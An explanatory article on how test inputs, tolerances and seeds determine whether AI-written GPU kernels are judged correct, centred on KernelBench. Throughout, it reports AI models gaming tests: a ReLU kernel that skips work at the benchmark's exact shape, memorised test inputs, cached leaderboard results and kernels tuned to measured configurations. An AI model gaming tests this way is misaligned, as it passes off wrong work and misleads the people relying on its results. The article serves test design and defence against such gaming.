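# Choosing test inputs for AI-written tensor code

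## How a kernel is tested against a reference

A kernel is a small program that runs one operation, or several fused together, on a graphics processing unit (GPU). Neural networks do nearly all their arithmetic inside kernels, but good kernels can take years to develop. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) points out that the first FlashAttention kernel appeared five years after the Transformer design it speeds up, and that moving it to a newer generation of NVIDIA chips took two more years. Researchers therefore use language models to write kernels. The usual way to check whether a new kernel is correct is to run it and a trusted program, the reference, on a few random inputs, and accept the kernel if the two outputs nearly agree. The choice of inputs determines which faults this test can reveal.

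ReLU, one of the simplest operations in a neural network, illustrates the main parts of a kernel test. It replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so [−1.5, 0.2, 3.0] becomes [0, 0.2, 3.0]. Its input is a tensor, an array of numbers with one or more dimensions. The shape of a tensor is its size along each dimension, which is 3 in this example; a table with 16 rows of 1,000 numbers has shape (16, 1000). The data type is the format of each number. 32-bit floating point (fp32) holds about seven decimal digits, while the 16-bit formats fp16 and bf16 use half the memory and hold fewer digits. A ReLU kernel typically assigns each element to its own GPU thread, which runs a line such as `out[i] = x[i] > 0 ? x[i] : 0`. The reference is a single call to PyTorch, a standard software library for neural networks.

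A pseudo-random generator produces the sequence of test values from a starting number, called the seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so a tester can rerun a failed test on identical inputs.

Testers sample inputs because they usually can't try them all. A GPU could run ReLU on every one of the roughly 4.3 billion bit patterns of a single fp32 number, but two such numbers have 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations, and real tensors hold millions of numbers. There is also no general procedure for deciding whether two programs are equivalent, a limit that Ouyang and colleagues trace to the halting problem. They settle for random testing, and argue that it suits AI kernels because these have little branching and their errors are mostly numerical.

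### The KernelBench check, step by step

The KernelBench benchmark contains 250 tasks: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 whole networks. Each task is a PyTorch class named `Model`. The language model must return a class named `ModelNew` that computes the same outputs faster. Code called a harness then runs the test as follows.

1. It calls the task's `get_inputs` function, which builds tensors of a fixed shape and fills them with random values. A companion function, `get_init_inputs`, supplies whatever the network needs at set-up.
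2. It runs `Model` on those tensors and keeps the output.
3. It runs `ModelNew` on the same tensors.
4. It compares the two outputs, first their shapes and then their values, element by element.
5. It repeats all this with fresh random values, and accepts the kernel only if every round matches.

The benchmark then times each kernel that passes. Its main score, fast₁, is the share of tasks on which the kernel both passes and runs faster than PyTorch, so everything reported afterwards depends on the comparison in step 4.

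### How close is close enough

The comparison allows a small difference, the tolerance. In the form that Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, gives for PyTorch's `allclose` function, an element passes if

|x − y| ≤ atol + rtol·|y|

where x is the kernel's value, y the reference's, atol an absolute tolerance and rtol a relative one. Set both to 0.01. If the reference value is 2.0, the allowance is 0.01 + 0.01 × 2.0 = 0.03, so 2.02 passes and 2.04 fails. If the reference value is 0.004, the allowance is 0.01004, and a kernel that returns 0 passes. For small outputs the absolute term does nearly all the work. One element outside its allowance fails the whole tensor.

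Requiring a kernel's output to equal the reference exactly would reject good kernels, because floating-point numbers have limited precision and the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. In fp32, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because neighbouring fp32 numbers of that size are 8 apart and the 1 is lost to rounding. Subtracting first and then adding the 1 gives 1. A GPU kernel splits a long sum among many threads, which rarely add in the reference's order. In a PyTorch forum thread, *Improving precision error in model parallel setting*, one participant summed the same 1,000 random numbers in two orders and got results about 0.0000038 apart. PyTorch does not guarantee bit-for-bit identical results even between its own releases, or between a CPU and a GPU, according to its *Numerical accuracy* (2026).

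No single error threshold suits every kernel, because how far a correct kernel's output can differ from the reference depends on the operation and the number format. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) estimate in *KernelBench-Verified* that the error of an fp32 sum grows with the square root of its length. For a million numbers that gives about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ × 1,000, or 0.00012, and a chain of such operations can approach 0.0006. In *MKEvolve* (2026), correct fp32 kernels differed from a CPU reference by at most 0.000000004 for softmax, which turns a row of numbers into proportions that sum to 1, and by about 0.001 for a two-dimensional convolution. In bf16, correct matrix multiplications were off by as much as 0.5.

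KernelBench's original tolerance of 0.01 is loose for fp32. PyTorch's testing helper defaults to a relative tolerance of 0.0000013 and an absolute tolerance of 0.00001 for that type, according to drisspg (2025). For a reference value of 2.0, KernelBench's allowance is about 2,400 times as wide. Hand-picked tolerances tend to be too loose. Sarkar (2026), in *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels*, measured the errors of correct kernels in a 26-kernel collection and found that those of one fp16 attention kernel justified a tolerance 2,184 times tighter than the one in use.

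A tolerance can also be scaled to the rounding error expected from the computation. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026) sets the absolute tolerance to at least the rounding unit times the square root of the number of terms summed times the largest reference value. One KernelBench example multiplies matrices with an inner dimension of 131,072, so each output is a sum of that many products, and the minimum tolerance is about 0.00004 times the largest reference value. *HPCAgent-Bench* also tested its tolerance by corrupting every kernel's correct output in 17 ways. The tolerance accepted the corrupted output in at most 7% of cases.

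### The original protocol and the current one

As first published, the KernelBench check used five random inputs, one shape per task, and an absolute and relative tolerance of 0.01. *KernelBench*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence lab, explains that the loose tolerance leaves room for lower precision and alternative algorithms. It adds that the single shape suits the project's aim of producing specialised kernels cheaply, and that using only five inputs keeps the evaluation fast.

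Ouyang and colleagues used 100 generated kernels to check whether five test inputs are enough. Fifty kernels matched the reference on all five inputs, and also on all 100 when tested with 100. Nineteen returned wrong values every time. The other 31 crashed, failed to compile or gave an output of the wrong shape. No kernel passed on some inputs and failed on others. This is decent evidence that a sixth input of the same kind adds little, but it doesn't show whether a different kind of input would reveal more errors.

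Much of the KernelBench protocol was still in use in 2026. Inspect Evals' *KernelBench*, a version in a UK government collection of AI evaluations, ran five trials by default that year and required all five to pass. Ecosyste.ms' *KernelBench*, a February 2026 copy of the repository's description, lists the same comparison on randomised inputs, now with optional support for fp16 and bf16. Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a 2025 revision that enlarged the input shapes, but each task still has only one shape. The shapes were enlarged because of timing. The ReLU task went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds, long enough that the time taken to launch a kernel no longer mattered.

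The revision also added `rand_mix`, a function that draws test values from several distributions, but the tasks use it only if the tester turns it on. Scaling Intelligence says the default inputs come from `torch.randn`, which samples from a bell curve centered on zero, whereas Zhang and colleagues say they are uniform between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues must be right about at least one task, because they found a ReLU kernel that passed by returning its input unchanged, and that kernel would have failed on negative numbers.

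The tolerance has changed most. Zhang and colleagues give the KernelBench default as 0.0001 in July 2026, and Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, describe the same fp32 value as a hardened variant, with a separate threshold for each data type. They applied both versions to 2,638 machine-written kernels that another system had already accepted. The old tolerance passed 93.7% of them and the new one 84.6%. Of those that passed the new one, 1,263 still failed at least one of the authors' own stricter checks, many of which use different inputs. (A large share of these failures concern NaN and infinity, which a kernel's author may never have meant to support.)

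When Zhang and colleagues tightened the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.0001, the share of single-operation tasks that GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99% to 83%. They attributed the drop to correct kernels that add in a different order, and chose 0.001 for their own tests. Their explanation is plausible for long sums, but the comparison cannot distinguish such kernels from slightly wrong ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 83% at both tolerances.

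### What has to happen for a test to reveal a bug

A test input exposes a bug only if it reaches the faulty code, the fault changes an intermediate value, and that change survives to the output and exceeds the tolerance there. Software testers call these conditions reachability, infection and propagation. Sarkar's *Correctness Illusion* experiments, which planted typical language-model mistakes in working kernels, show how each condition can fail.

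A test can expose a bug only if its input reaches the faulty code. For example, one softmax kernel pads incomplete blocks with 0 instead of minus infinity. Softmax exponentiates its inputs, so each padded 0 adds e⁰ = 1 to the total. The row [0, 0, 0], padded to four places, therefore yields quarters instead of thirds. A row of 256 numbers fills the block, so the kernel adds no padding and its output is correct.

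A faulty line can also run and still produce the correct output. A matrix-multiplication kernel should add each new product to a running total, but writing `acc =` in place of `acc +=` overwrites the total. If the inner dimension is 1, there is only one product to add to the initial 0, so both versions give the same result.

Propagation fails in two ways. A later operation may erase the error. If a kernel multiplies matrices and then applies ReLU, for example, an incorrect −5 and a correct −3 both become 0. The error may also reach the output but fall within the tolerance. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by 0.01, and one planted bug multiplies them by 0.1 instead. For an input of −0.1, the kernel returns −0.01 and the reference returns −0.001, a difference of 0.009, which is just within the original tolerance. For an input of −1, the difference is 0.09, and the kernel fails. On some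 benchmark tasks, the correct output hardly varies, so almost no input lets the harness detect an error.

Random tensors are more effective against these obstacles than their number suggests. If an operation treats each element separately, a tensor of a million elements tests it a million times, so one round of normally distributed inputs would expose the leaky ReLU bug. The softmax bug depends on the length of the row, so the same tensor counts as only one test for it.

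A tester can also catch an error before later operations mask it by checking intermediate results. *MKEvolve* compares each intermediate tensor with its counterpart in the reference, using a tolerance set from 20 runs of a correct version. This requires a kernel that is split into pieces, because a fully fused kernel never writes its intermediate values to memory.

### Why it matters that a model wrote the kernel

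All this also applies to kernels that people write. Using a language model changes the number of attempts and what happens to the ones that pass.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of a model's attempts are correct, 1% are wrong in a way the test misses, and 97% fail the test. A single attempt then has a one in a hundred chance of producing a faulty kernel that is accepted. If the model retries until an attempt passes, the chance that it ends with a faulty kernel rises to one in three, because the failed attempts are discarded, even though the test is no less accurate. Picking the fastest kernel among those that pass can raise the share of faulty kernels further, because a kernel that skips some of the required work often runs faster.

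Retrying is normal practice. Ouyang and colleagues raised DeepSeek-V3's fast₁ score on the short sequences from 4% to 37% by drawing 100 samples per task instead of one. *RESOLVE* (2026), a study of kernel validation, had GPT-5.6 Sol retry each of 100 tasks until its kernel passed the benchmark's own tests. PyTorch's *KernelFalcon* agent searches in parallel and reached 100% correctness on the 250 KernelBench tasks, where "correctness" can only mean passing the check.

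Reinforcement learning also changes the model, making it more likely to produce whatever earned a reward. If the reward comes from the test, an incorrect kernel that passes earns as much as a correct one, and the model then produces more like it. The training environment for *Dr. Kernel*, a model trained this way, includes a check for reward hacking.

An incorrect kernel may be a failed attempt at the task, or it may be reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting the test rather than doing the task. Zhang and colleagues found both in kernels by GPT-5.5. A normalisation kernel had an honest bug. It computed variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, a textbook formula that loses precision when the two are nearly equal. Its error stayed below 0.0001 on the standard inputs but reached 0.236 when the researchers multiplied those inputs by three. The ReLU kernel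 that returned its input was a reward hack. It did so only after checking that the tensor had the benchmark's exact shape, which an accidental bug would not do.

Comparing outputs can't distinguish a deliberate shortcut from a mistake. If a ReLU kernel returns the wrong answer for −2, the cause may be a shortcut or a reversed inequality sign. Reading the code doesn't always settle the question. Zhang and colleagues had two language models review 453 fast kernels that had passed their extra tests. Both models flagged the same six kernels, two of which turned out to be legitimate. Each model also flagged kernels that the other cleared, 42 in all.

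A model that can see the test inputs, or learn them from repeated feedback, can write a kernel that is correct only on those inputs. An accidental bug doesn't adapt to the tests in this way, so an input that triggers it once will trigger it again.

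## Fixed seeds, repeated draws and predictable tests

A fixed seed makes a test repeatable for debugging, but it also makes the test predictable. If a harness always uses seed 42, every evaluation uses the same tensors, and a kernel can recognise them and return stored outputs instead of computing the results. AI coding agents sometimes store answers. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes a "compiler" that was really a 2,900-line hash table of memorised test inputs.

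### Fresh seeds, kept on record

A harness can make a test repeatable but unpredictable by drawing a new seed after the author has submitted the kernel, generating the inputs from it, and logging the seed with the result. The author can't prepare for those inputs, but anyone can regenerate them afterwards. Logging the seed also takes much less space than saving the inputs. A 64-bit seed takes up eight bytes, while the input to KernelBench's ReLU task, a 4,096 × 393,216 tensor, takes up 6.4 gigabytes in fp32. The seed has to come from a large range, because a harness that picks a number from 0 to 999 has only a thousand possible tests, and a program could store the outputs for all of them if they are small.

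Regenerating a tensor from its seed also requires the same generator, which a software update may change. Sarkar derives every test case from one master seed but saves the full input of each failing case, so replaying it doesn't depend on the generator. The replayed cases gave the same verdicts, bit for bit.

Inputs should also change within an evaluation. A benchmark usually runs a kernel many times. If every run uses the same tensors, a kernel can compute the answer during warm-up and return it from memory during the timed runs. Twinkle's *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran* is an AI agent's own account of an entry that reused cached results. The entry topped a leaderboard of GPU MODE, a GPU programming community, at 1.2 milliseconds against 7.1 for second place, and later came off the ranking. A harness can prevent this by generating different inputs for the warm-up and for each timed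 phase. The reference and the kernel still do the same work if the harness uses the same private list of seeds for both.

With fresh seeds, a kernel can pass one evaluation and fail the next. Shah and Shrestha ran their comparison of 2,638 kernels twice, and the number that passed KernelBench's check but failed theirs fell from 1,487 to 1,482. Logging the seeds wouldn't make every such result repeatable, because 126 of the kernels were themselves nondeterministic.

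Changing the seed also doesn't catch a shortcut that works for every seed. The ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged would still have passed, because a new seed would only have produced different positive values.

### What repeated draws can catch

Suppose a share p of all possible inputs exposes a bug. One random input misses the bug with probability 1 − p, and n independent inputs all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of catching it is therefore

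1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each random draw has a 1% chance of exposing a bug, five draws catch it 4.9% of the time and 1,000 draws catch it 99.996% of the time. If the chance per draw is one in a billion, 1,000 draws have about a one in a million chance of catching it.

By the same formula, a kernel that is wrong on 45% of inputs still has a 5% chance of passing five draws, so passing them is weak evidence that a kernel is correct. The chance is also 5% for a kernel that is wrong on 3% of inputs and tested with 100 draws, or wrong on 0.3% and tested with 1,000.

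In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to write kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's GPU programming language. They counted a kernel as correct only if it matched the reference on 1,000 random inputs. They write that they found the usual five insufficient, but they don't report how many kernels passed five and failed a later one. In KernelBench's own experiment with 100 kernels, none did. Both findings may be accurate, since reinforcement learning rewards whatever passes and so favours kernels that are wrong only rarely. The extra inputs add little time. At 7 milliseconds a run, 1,000 runs of the ReLU task take seven seconds, and Li and colleagues spent 30 minutes timing each candidate.

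More draws also give a correct kernel more chances to fail. If rounding pushes a correct kernel outside the tolerance on one input in 10,000, it fails a 1,000-input test 9.5% of the time. A tester who raises the number of draws may need to recheck the tolerance.

The share p of draws that expose a bug depends on how the harness draws its inputs as well as on the bug. The softmax kernel that pads with 0 instead of minus infinity failed on none of Sarkar's 10 draws at regular shapes, but on 13 of 30 when the shapes varied more widely. When the row length needs no padding, p is zero, so even 1,000 draws would miss the bug. If p is 13/30, five draws would catch it 94% of the time.

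### One large tensor, many tests or one

For a bug that affects single elements, each element counts as a draw. The ReLU tensor has 1.6 billion of them, so one run has an 80% chance of catching a bug that affects one value in a billion.

This advantage disappears when a bug depends on many elements at once. For example, a kernel that finds the largest number in each row might start its running maximum at 0 instead of minus infinity. It then gives a wrong answer only if every number in the row is negative. With values from a bell curve centred on zero, the chance of that is about one in a billion for a row of 30 numbers (½ to the power 30) and about 10⁻³⁰¹ for a row of 1,000. A tensor with a million rows of 1,000 contains a billion numbers but gives only a million chances to trigger the bug, so random testing will almost certainly miss it, while a test that deliberately includes one row of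 negative numbers will catch it.

A large tensor can hide an error if the operation averages its elements. Zhang and colleagues found a case in a kernel written by the model Kimi K2.6. The task multiplies a 32,768 × 32,768 table of predictions by a list of targets, each +1 or −1, and returns the mean of a simple function of the products. The kernel used the target for each row instead of the target for each column, so about half the products had the wrong sign. But on the standard random inputs, the right and wrong means typically differ by only about 0.00001, well within the tolerance of about 0.002. Doubling both sides of the table would halve the difference. No realistic number of new seeds would reveal this bug, but a small table with unequal predictions could.

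*Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes the same effect across KernelBench. The outputs of loss functions and averages become almost independent of the seed as the tensors grow. METR repaired some of these tasks by also randomising the variance of the inputs, so that the correct answer changes from one draw to the next. Without such a change, even a stored answer can pass a test that uses fresh inputs. Li and colleagues saw kernels save an output under the memory address of its input and return it when new values arrived at the same address. This should always fail, but in a few cases the old output was close enough to the correct one to pass.

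### Kernels that fit the settings of the test

Random values don't make a test unpredictable if everything else about it stays fixed. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) studied what happens when a model improves a kernel repeatedly against a few known settings. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 wrote kernels in Metal, Apple's GPU language, for 10 scientific computations (the Metal-Sci suite) and 12 cryptographic ones (Metal-ZK).

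Each search began with a simple working kernel. In every round, the model received the task description, its previous kernel and the results, and wrote a new version. The harness ran that version on the task's measured configurations, usually three. A configuration is a set of parameters, such as the problem size, that the kernel reads when it runs. The score was the average fraction of the hardware's top speed, or zero if any output was wrong. The new kernel replaced the current best only if it scored higher. After 10 to 15 rounds, the harness tested the best kernel once on a hidden configuration, whose results the model never saw.

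The searches produced 53 kernels that were at least 5% faster than the starting kernel on the measured configurations. On the hidden configuration, 16 of these (30%) gave wrong results or were less than 5% faster. No prompt included an instruction to game the test. Gallego sorts the ways of fitting the test into four kinds, one of which is not included in the count of 16.

The most common pattern, with nine cases, was a kernel that had a fast path for the measured configurations and left the rest slow. In one cryptographic task, every measured configuration had degree 2. Opus 4.7 wrote a special branch for degree 2 that made the kernel 8.14 times as fast, but at the hidden degree of 3 it ran at 0.90 times the starting speed. Another Opus kernel used a faster multiplication routine instead of a special branch. The routine needed more of the GPU's registers, its small, fast on-chip storage.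 In the hidden configuration, each thread called the routine 15 times instead of three, the registers overflowed, and the kernel ran at 0.34 times the starting speed.

Two kernels had wrong code on a path that the measured configurations never reached. Opus 4.7 wrote versions of a statistical sampler for 8, 16 and 32 dimensions and sent all other sizes to the 32-dimension version, which gave wrong results for the hidden size of 24. Gemini used a slightly wrong constant in the arithmetic for a second number system.

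Three kernels relied on the statistics of the measured data or on its small problem sizes. Gemini wrote one that sorted points into buckets and assumed they would spread evenly. It was 6.87 times as fast as the original on evenly spread data, but only 2% faster when the hidden data put about 38% of the points into one bucket.

The remaining two of the sixteen were harmless, because the hidden configuration already ran at the hardware's limit and left nothing to gain.

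The fourth kind of fitting involved kernels that passed. Three task descriptions had revealed the hidden configuration by mistake, and four winning kernels contained a branch written for it. Gallego reran those three tasks with all three models, with and without the disclosure. Four kernels from the new runs with the disclosure had branches that depended on it, and none of these branches appeared in the runs without it. The effect on performance is less clear. Without the disclosure, GPT-5.5's speed on the hidden configuration of one task fell from 2.31 to 0.68 times the original, but Gemini's rose from 0.54 to 2.17, and Opus went from wrong results to 2.29. With one run per condition, chance could explain much of this.

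The 30% figure overstates how often the kernels were incorrect. Only two of the 53 kernels gave wrong results on the hidden configuration. The other fourteen failures gave correct results but fell short of the 5% speed gain. The study also used a single chip and mostly ran one search per task and model. Still, it shows that a kernel can fit a test closely without anyone intending it, and that a wrong branch can remain through a whole search if no test reaches it.

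### Why hidden tests need a large range

Hiding a configuration helps little if a model can guess it. For one of the cryptographic tasks, public standards list only a few possible moduli (the numbers at which arithmetic wraps round to zero), so a kernel can include a branch for each. In Gallego's rerun, GPT-5.5 wrote a branch for a hidden 32-byte width because 32 bytes is a standard size. The model tuned every branch and the kernel stayed fast, but the hidden test measured the model's knowledge of the standard.

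If the harness instead picks a problem size at random from 100,000 equally likely values, a kernel with ten special branches has a one in 10,000 chance of having named the right one. Gallego proves a general version. Suppose a kernel can treat at most L named configurations specially, each changing its score by at most σ, and no configuration has a probability above μ. If the harness scores kernels on N randomly drawn configurations, the measured score exceeds the true average by at most

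2σL√(μ/N)

on average. With 128 named configurations, 2,048 draws and μ = 0.00001, the excess is at most 0.018σ. A fresh 64-bit seed works for the same reason: it has 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, so naming some of them is useless.

The proof covers only kernels that single out individual configurations. A kernel can also branch on a range, such as all sizes below 1,000, or assume evenly spread data, as Gemini's bucket kernel did. Having many possible tests does not protect against these kernels unless the tests also vary the property the kernel relies on.

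### What to tell the kernel's author

The standard KernelBench prompt includes the function that generates the test inputs, which shows the model their shapes and how the harness draws their values. Zhang and colleagues withheld this information for four tasks. In each, a fast kernel had passed their hidden tests, which rescale and negate the standard inputs, but a code review had judged it to be a hack. They removed the input functions, sizes and distributions from the prompts, kept the reference code, and added notes naming each tensor's dimensions without giving their sizes. None of the four shortcuts appeared in the regenerated kernels.

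This is weak evidence that hiding the inputs works. A second attempt might have avoided the shortcuts even with the original prompt, and the researchers don't report such a comparison. Some of the four also aren't clearly exploitation. The kernel that mixed up rows and columns could just have an indexing mistake. Another computed running products and stopped once a product reached exactly zero, leaving the rest of the output at zero. That is correct unless NaN or infinity comes later, since zero times any finite number is zero.

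Withholding everything also has a drawback, because fast kernels depend on knowing the sizes. In one of the benchmark's tasks, GPT-5.5 wrote a loop over exactly 64 channels. Knowing the count in advance lets the compiler unroll the loop and keep intermediate values in registers, and the kernel ran 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch. (Whether a kernel should be allowed to work only at the tested shape is a separate question.) Zhang and colleagues applied the blind prompts to only four tasks because someone had to write the notes on dimensions by hand. A simpler compromise is to disclose the shapes and the range of inputs that the kernel must support, but keep the value generator private.

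Instructions not to hardcode values are a poor substitute for hidden test inputs. The description of Gallego's degree-2 task included a rule against hardcoding configuration values. The winning kernel read the degree at run time, as required, but then branched on whether it was 2.

### How failed attempts reveal a hidden test

A hidden test becomes less useful each time the kernel's author sees its results. Zhang and colleagues, who gave each model a single turn, warn that a model told which hidden tests it failed could adjust its kernel to pass those tests without fixing the bug. Even a pass or fail gives the author one bit. After k results, the author could have arrived at any of up to 2ᵏ different kernels, and the test has to be reliable for all of them.

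Gallego turns this into a bound. Let scores span a range B, let the harness use N randomly drawn configurations, and let the author receive k bits of feedback. With 95% confidence, the kernel's true average score is then no more than

B√(((k + 1) ln 2 + ln 20) / 2N)

below its measured score. For ten rounds with one bit each and three configurations, this comes to 1.33B, more than the whole range, so the bound guarantees nothing. Reducing it to 0.1B takes about 530 configurations. If each round instead returns detailed speeds, as Gallego's harness did, it takes about 67,000. These are worst-case figures, and a real model will extract much less from its feedback than the bound allows.

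Experiments give mixed evidence on whether long searches increase reward hacking. In an earlier study included in *SpecBench*, Zhao and colleagues let agents optimise kernels for 43 KernelBench tasks over 100 steps. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel ran faster alone but did not speed up the training of a full model. The rate rose from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100. This measure gives little evidence about wrong outputs, since a correct and faster kernel also counts as a hack if it doesn't speed up training. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) used a similar measure but found that reward hacking declined over successive versions of an agent selected by score. However, the selection used other kinds of task, so the agents had no chance to fit the kernel tests.

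A developer still needs to see failing inputs to fix a kernel. The harness can release the seed of a failed test for debugging and keep that test as a permanent check against the same bug. The final decision should be based on new seeds and configurations that were not used in the search. If the developer sees those results and tries again, the next decision needs another new set.

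## Values that leave parts of the computation untested

A new seed changes the test values but not the input distribution they are drawn from, such as a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 or a normal distribution centred on zero. Uniform values between 0 and 1 will never trigger a fault that affects only negative numbers, whatever the seed and however many values the harness draws. Faults can also stay hidden because the values are too small, too large or independent of one another.

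### What KernelBench draws by default

Several published KernelBench tasks use `torch.rand`, which gives uniform values from 0 up to, but not including, 1, instead of `torch.randn`, the default that Scaling Intelligence gives. Zhang and colleagues print three of these tasks (ReLU, hinge loss and cumulative product). *STARK* (2025), which describes a team of AI agents that write kernels, prints two more. One of those two has a 4,096 × 393,216 tensor, the same size as the enlarged ReLU task, so it must come from the revised benchmark.

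The current tasks therefore seem to use mostly uniform inputs. The statement about `torch.randn` may describe an earlier version, since the small example that *STARK* includes in its prompts still uses `torch.randn`. If the revision switched from normal to uniform values, it removed every negative number from those inputs.

### Sign

GPT-5.5 wrote a ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged at the benchmark's exact shape and ran an ordinary, correct ReLU at any other shape. Every benchmark input was positive, so the unchanged input was the correct output and the kernel passed the standard test. It ran 374 times as fast as PyTorch, the largest speedup Zhang and colleagues recorded. When they negated the inputs, the correct output was zero everywhere, but the kernel's output was off by as much as 1.0.

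Only a change of sign could expose this kernel. Larger values are still positive, and a new shape triggers the correct code.

The speed was also a warning. A ReLU kernel has to read 6.4 gigabytes and write another 6.4. At the 3.35 terabytes per second that Scaling Intelligence gives for an NVIDIA H100, this takes at least 3.8 milliseconds. PyTorch takes 6.97 on that chip, so a correct kernel could be at most about 1.8 times as fast. (The 374-fold figure comes from the newer H200, but the same reasoning applies.)

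Tests can miss accidental faults in the same way. The leaky ReLU bug that Sarkar planted affects only negative numbers. *RESOLVE* reports two empty kernels by GPT-5.6 Sol that passed KernelBench's own tests. One was meant to compute ELU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces a negative x with eˣ − 1, and the other hardtanh, which clips numbers to the range from −1 to 1. Both functions leave numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged, so code that returns its input would pass a test that uses only those numbers. The empty kernels probably passed for this reason, although leftover results in memory could also explain it.

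Negating the inputs would expose the ELU kernel, because −0.5 should become −0.39, but not the hardtanh kernel, which should leave −0.5 unchanged. Exposing the hardtanh kernel takes inputs above 1 or below −1.

Other faults show up only when one tensor contains both positive and negative values. Suppose a kernel should add the absolute values in each row, but instead takes the absolute value of the row's sum. For [0.2, 0.7] and for [−0.2, −0.7], both methods give 0.9. For [−0.2, 0.7], the correct answer is 0.9, but the kernel returns 0.5.

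### Magnitude

Normalisation layers subtract the mean from each number in a group and divide by the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Algebraically, it equals E[x²] − E[x]², where E stands for the average. GPT-5.5's faulty normalisation kernel used this second formula, which needs only one pass over the data.

The formula's loss of precision is easy to see on an imaginary computer that keeps four significant digits:

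| Values | E[x²] | E[x]² | Computed variance | True variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.04667 | 0.04 | 0.00667 | 0.00667 |
| 10.1, 10.2, 10.3 | 104.0 | 104.0 | 0 | 0.00667 |

The spread is the same in both rows, but in the second row rounding removes the digits that contain it. Subtracting the mean first avoids the problem, because the differences from the mean are −0.1, 0 and 0.1 in both rows.

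GPT-5.5's kernel applies Swish (a smooth relative of ReLU) and adds a bias before it normalises. Its error was negligible on the standard inputs but rose to 0.236 when Zhang and colleagues multiplied those inputs by 3, and to 0.089 when they multiplied them by 0.01. They attribute the first increase to cancellation between larger numbers and the second to a tiny variance.

Scaling alone doesn't make the cancellation worse, though. Tripling every x multiplies both E[x²] and E[x]² by nine, so the subtraction loses about the same share of its digits. Other parts of the kernel must matter too. The kernel computes the variance after applying Swish and adding a fixed bias, and neither step scales in proportion to the input. It also adds a small constant, ε, to the variance before dividing.

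Tests can also miss a fault because their inputs are too large. Suppose a normalisation kernel leaves out ε, a constant of 0.00001 that should be added to the variance. Uniform values between 0 and 1 have a variance of about 0.083, so the omission changes the largest outputs by only about 0.0001. If the inputs are multiplied by 0.01, the variance drops to about 0.0000083, which is smaller than ε. The largest correct output is then 1.17, but the faulty kernel returns 1.73.

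Adding a constant to the inputs tests the one-pass formula more directly. Values between 1,000 and 1,001 still have a variance of 0.083, but their squares are around a million, where neighbouring fp32 numbers are 0.0625 apart. The formula can then only return a multiple of 0.0625, so its closest possible answer is 25% too low. It can also return a negative variance, which has no real square root.

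In fp32, eˣ overflows once x passes about 88.7, so correct softmax kernels first subtract the largest value in the row, which doesn't change the result. A kernel that skips this step works on ordinary inputs but returns NaN for a row of 100s, because it divides infinity by infinity. Tests that use uniform values between 0 and 1 can't reveal the omission, even if those values are tripled.

Some harnesses include inputs for such cases. *AutoKernel* (2026), a system in which an AI agent repeatedly edits and tests kernels, tests softmax on rows of large identical values, matrix multiplication on values with a very wide range of magnitudes, and normalisation on inputs with almost no variance. *KernelBenchX* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written kernels, runs the same two tests for every task, one with normally distributed values and one with 0.1% of the values multiplied by 50. About 4% of those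 outliers would exceed 88.7, the point at which the exponential overflows in float32. A tensor of a million elements would therefore contain around 38 values that overflow a softmax that doesn't subtract the row maximum first.

Test values that are too large or too small can both hide a scaling bug. Attention, the operation that lets a Transformer weigh one part of its input against another, divides its scores by √D before applying softmax, where D is the length of the vectors it compares. *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs* (Sarkar, 2026) lists a kernel without this division among the bugs that depend on magnitude. If D is 64, a correct kernel divides by 8. Scores of 8 and 0 expose the bug, because the first score should get a weight of 0.73 and the faulty kernel gives it 0.9997. Scores of 800 and 0 hide it, because both kernels give weights that round to 1. Scores of 0.0008 and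 0 also hide it, because both give 0.500 to three decimal places.

### Independence

Random tests usually draw each number independently. They can therefore miss a kernel that combines the wrong numbers, as happened with the Kimi K2.6 kernel that used row targets in place of column targets. The task was to compute hinge loss, which is max(0, 1 − pt) for a prediction p and a target t, averaged over the whole table.

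The size of the resulting error follows from the input distribution. Let n be 32,768, the number of rows and of columns, and let pᵢⱼ be the prediction in row i and column j. Every prediction is below 1, so 1 − pt is never negative and the maximum has no effect. The faulty mean minus the correct one is then

(1/n²) Σ pᵢⱼ(tⱼ − tᵢ)

summed over the whole table. Write each prediction as ½ + q, where q has mean 0 and variance 1/12. The halves cancel, because the row targets and the column targets are the same list and have the same total. In the remaining terms, tⱼ − tᵢ is 0 about half the time and ±2 otherwise, so its square averages 2. Each term therefore has a variance of about 2/12, or 1/6. The n² independent terms together have a variance of n²/6, and dividing their sum by n² gives a standard deviation of

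√(1/6) / n ≈ 0.41 / 32,768 ≈ 0.000012

Zhang and colleagues set both the absolute and the relative tolerance to 0.001. The loss is close to 1, so the allowed error is about 0.002, or 160 times the typical error.

Rescaling the inputs doesn't help. The targets are floating-point numbers too, so negating the inputs changes the sign of both p and t, which leaves their product the same and repeats the original test. Tripling both raises the typical error to about 0.00006, which is still far within the tolerance.

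An input with a pattern across its columns exposes the bug. For example, if two rows both contain [0.9, 0.1] and the targets are +1 and −1, the correct losses are 0.1 and 1.1 in each row, which average 0.6. The faulty kernel applies +1 to the whole first row and −1 to the whole second row, so its losses are 0.1, 0.9, 1.9 and 1.1, which average 1.0.

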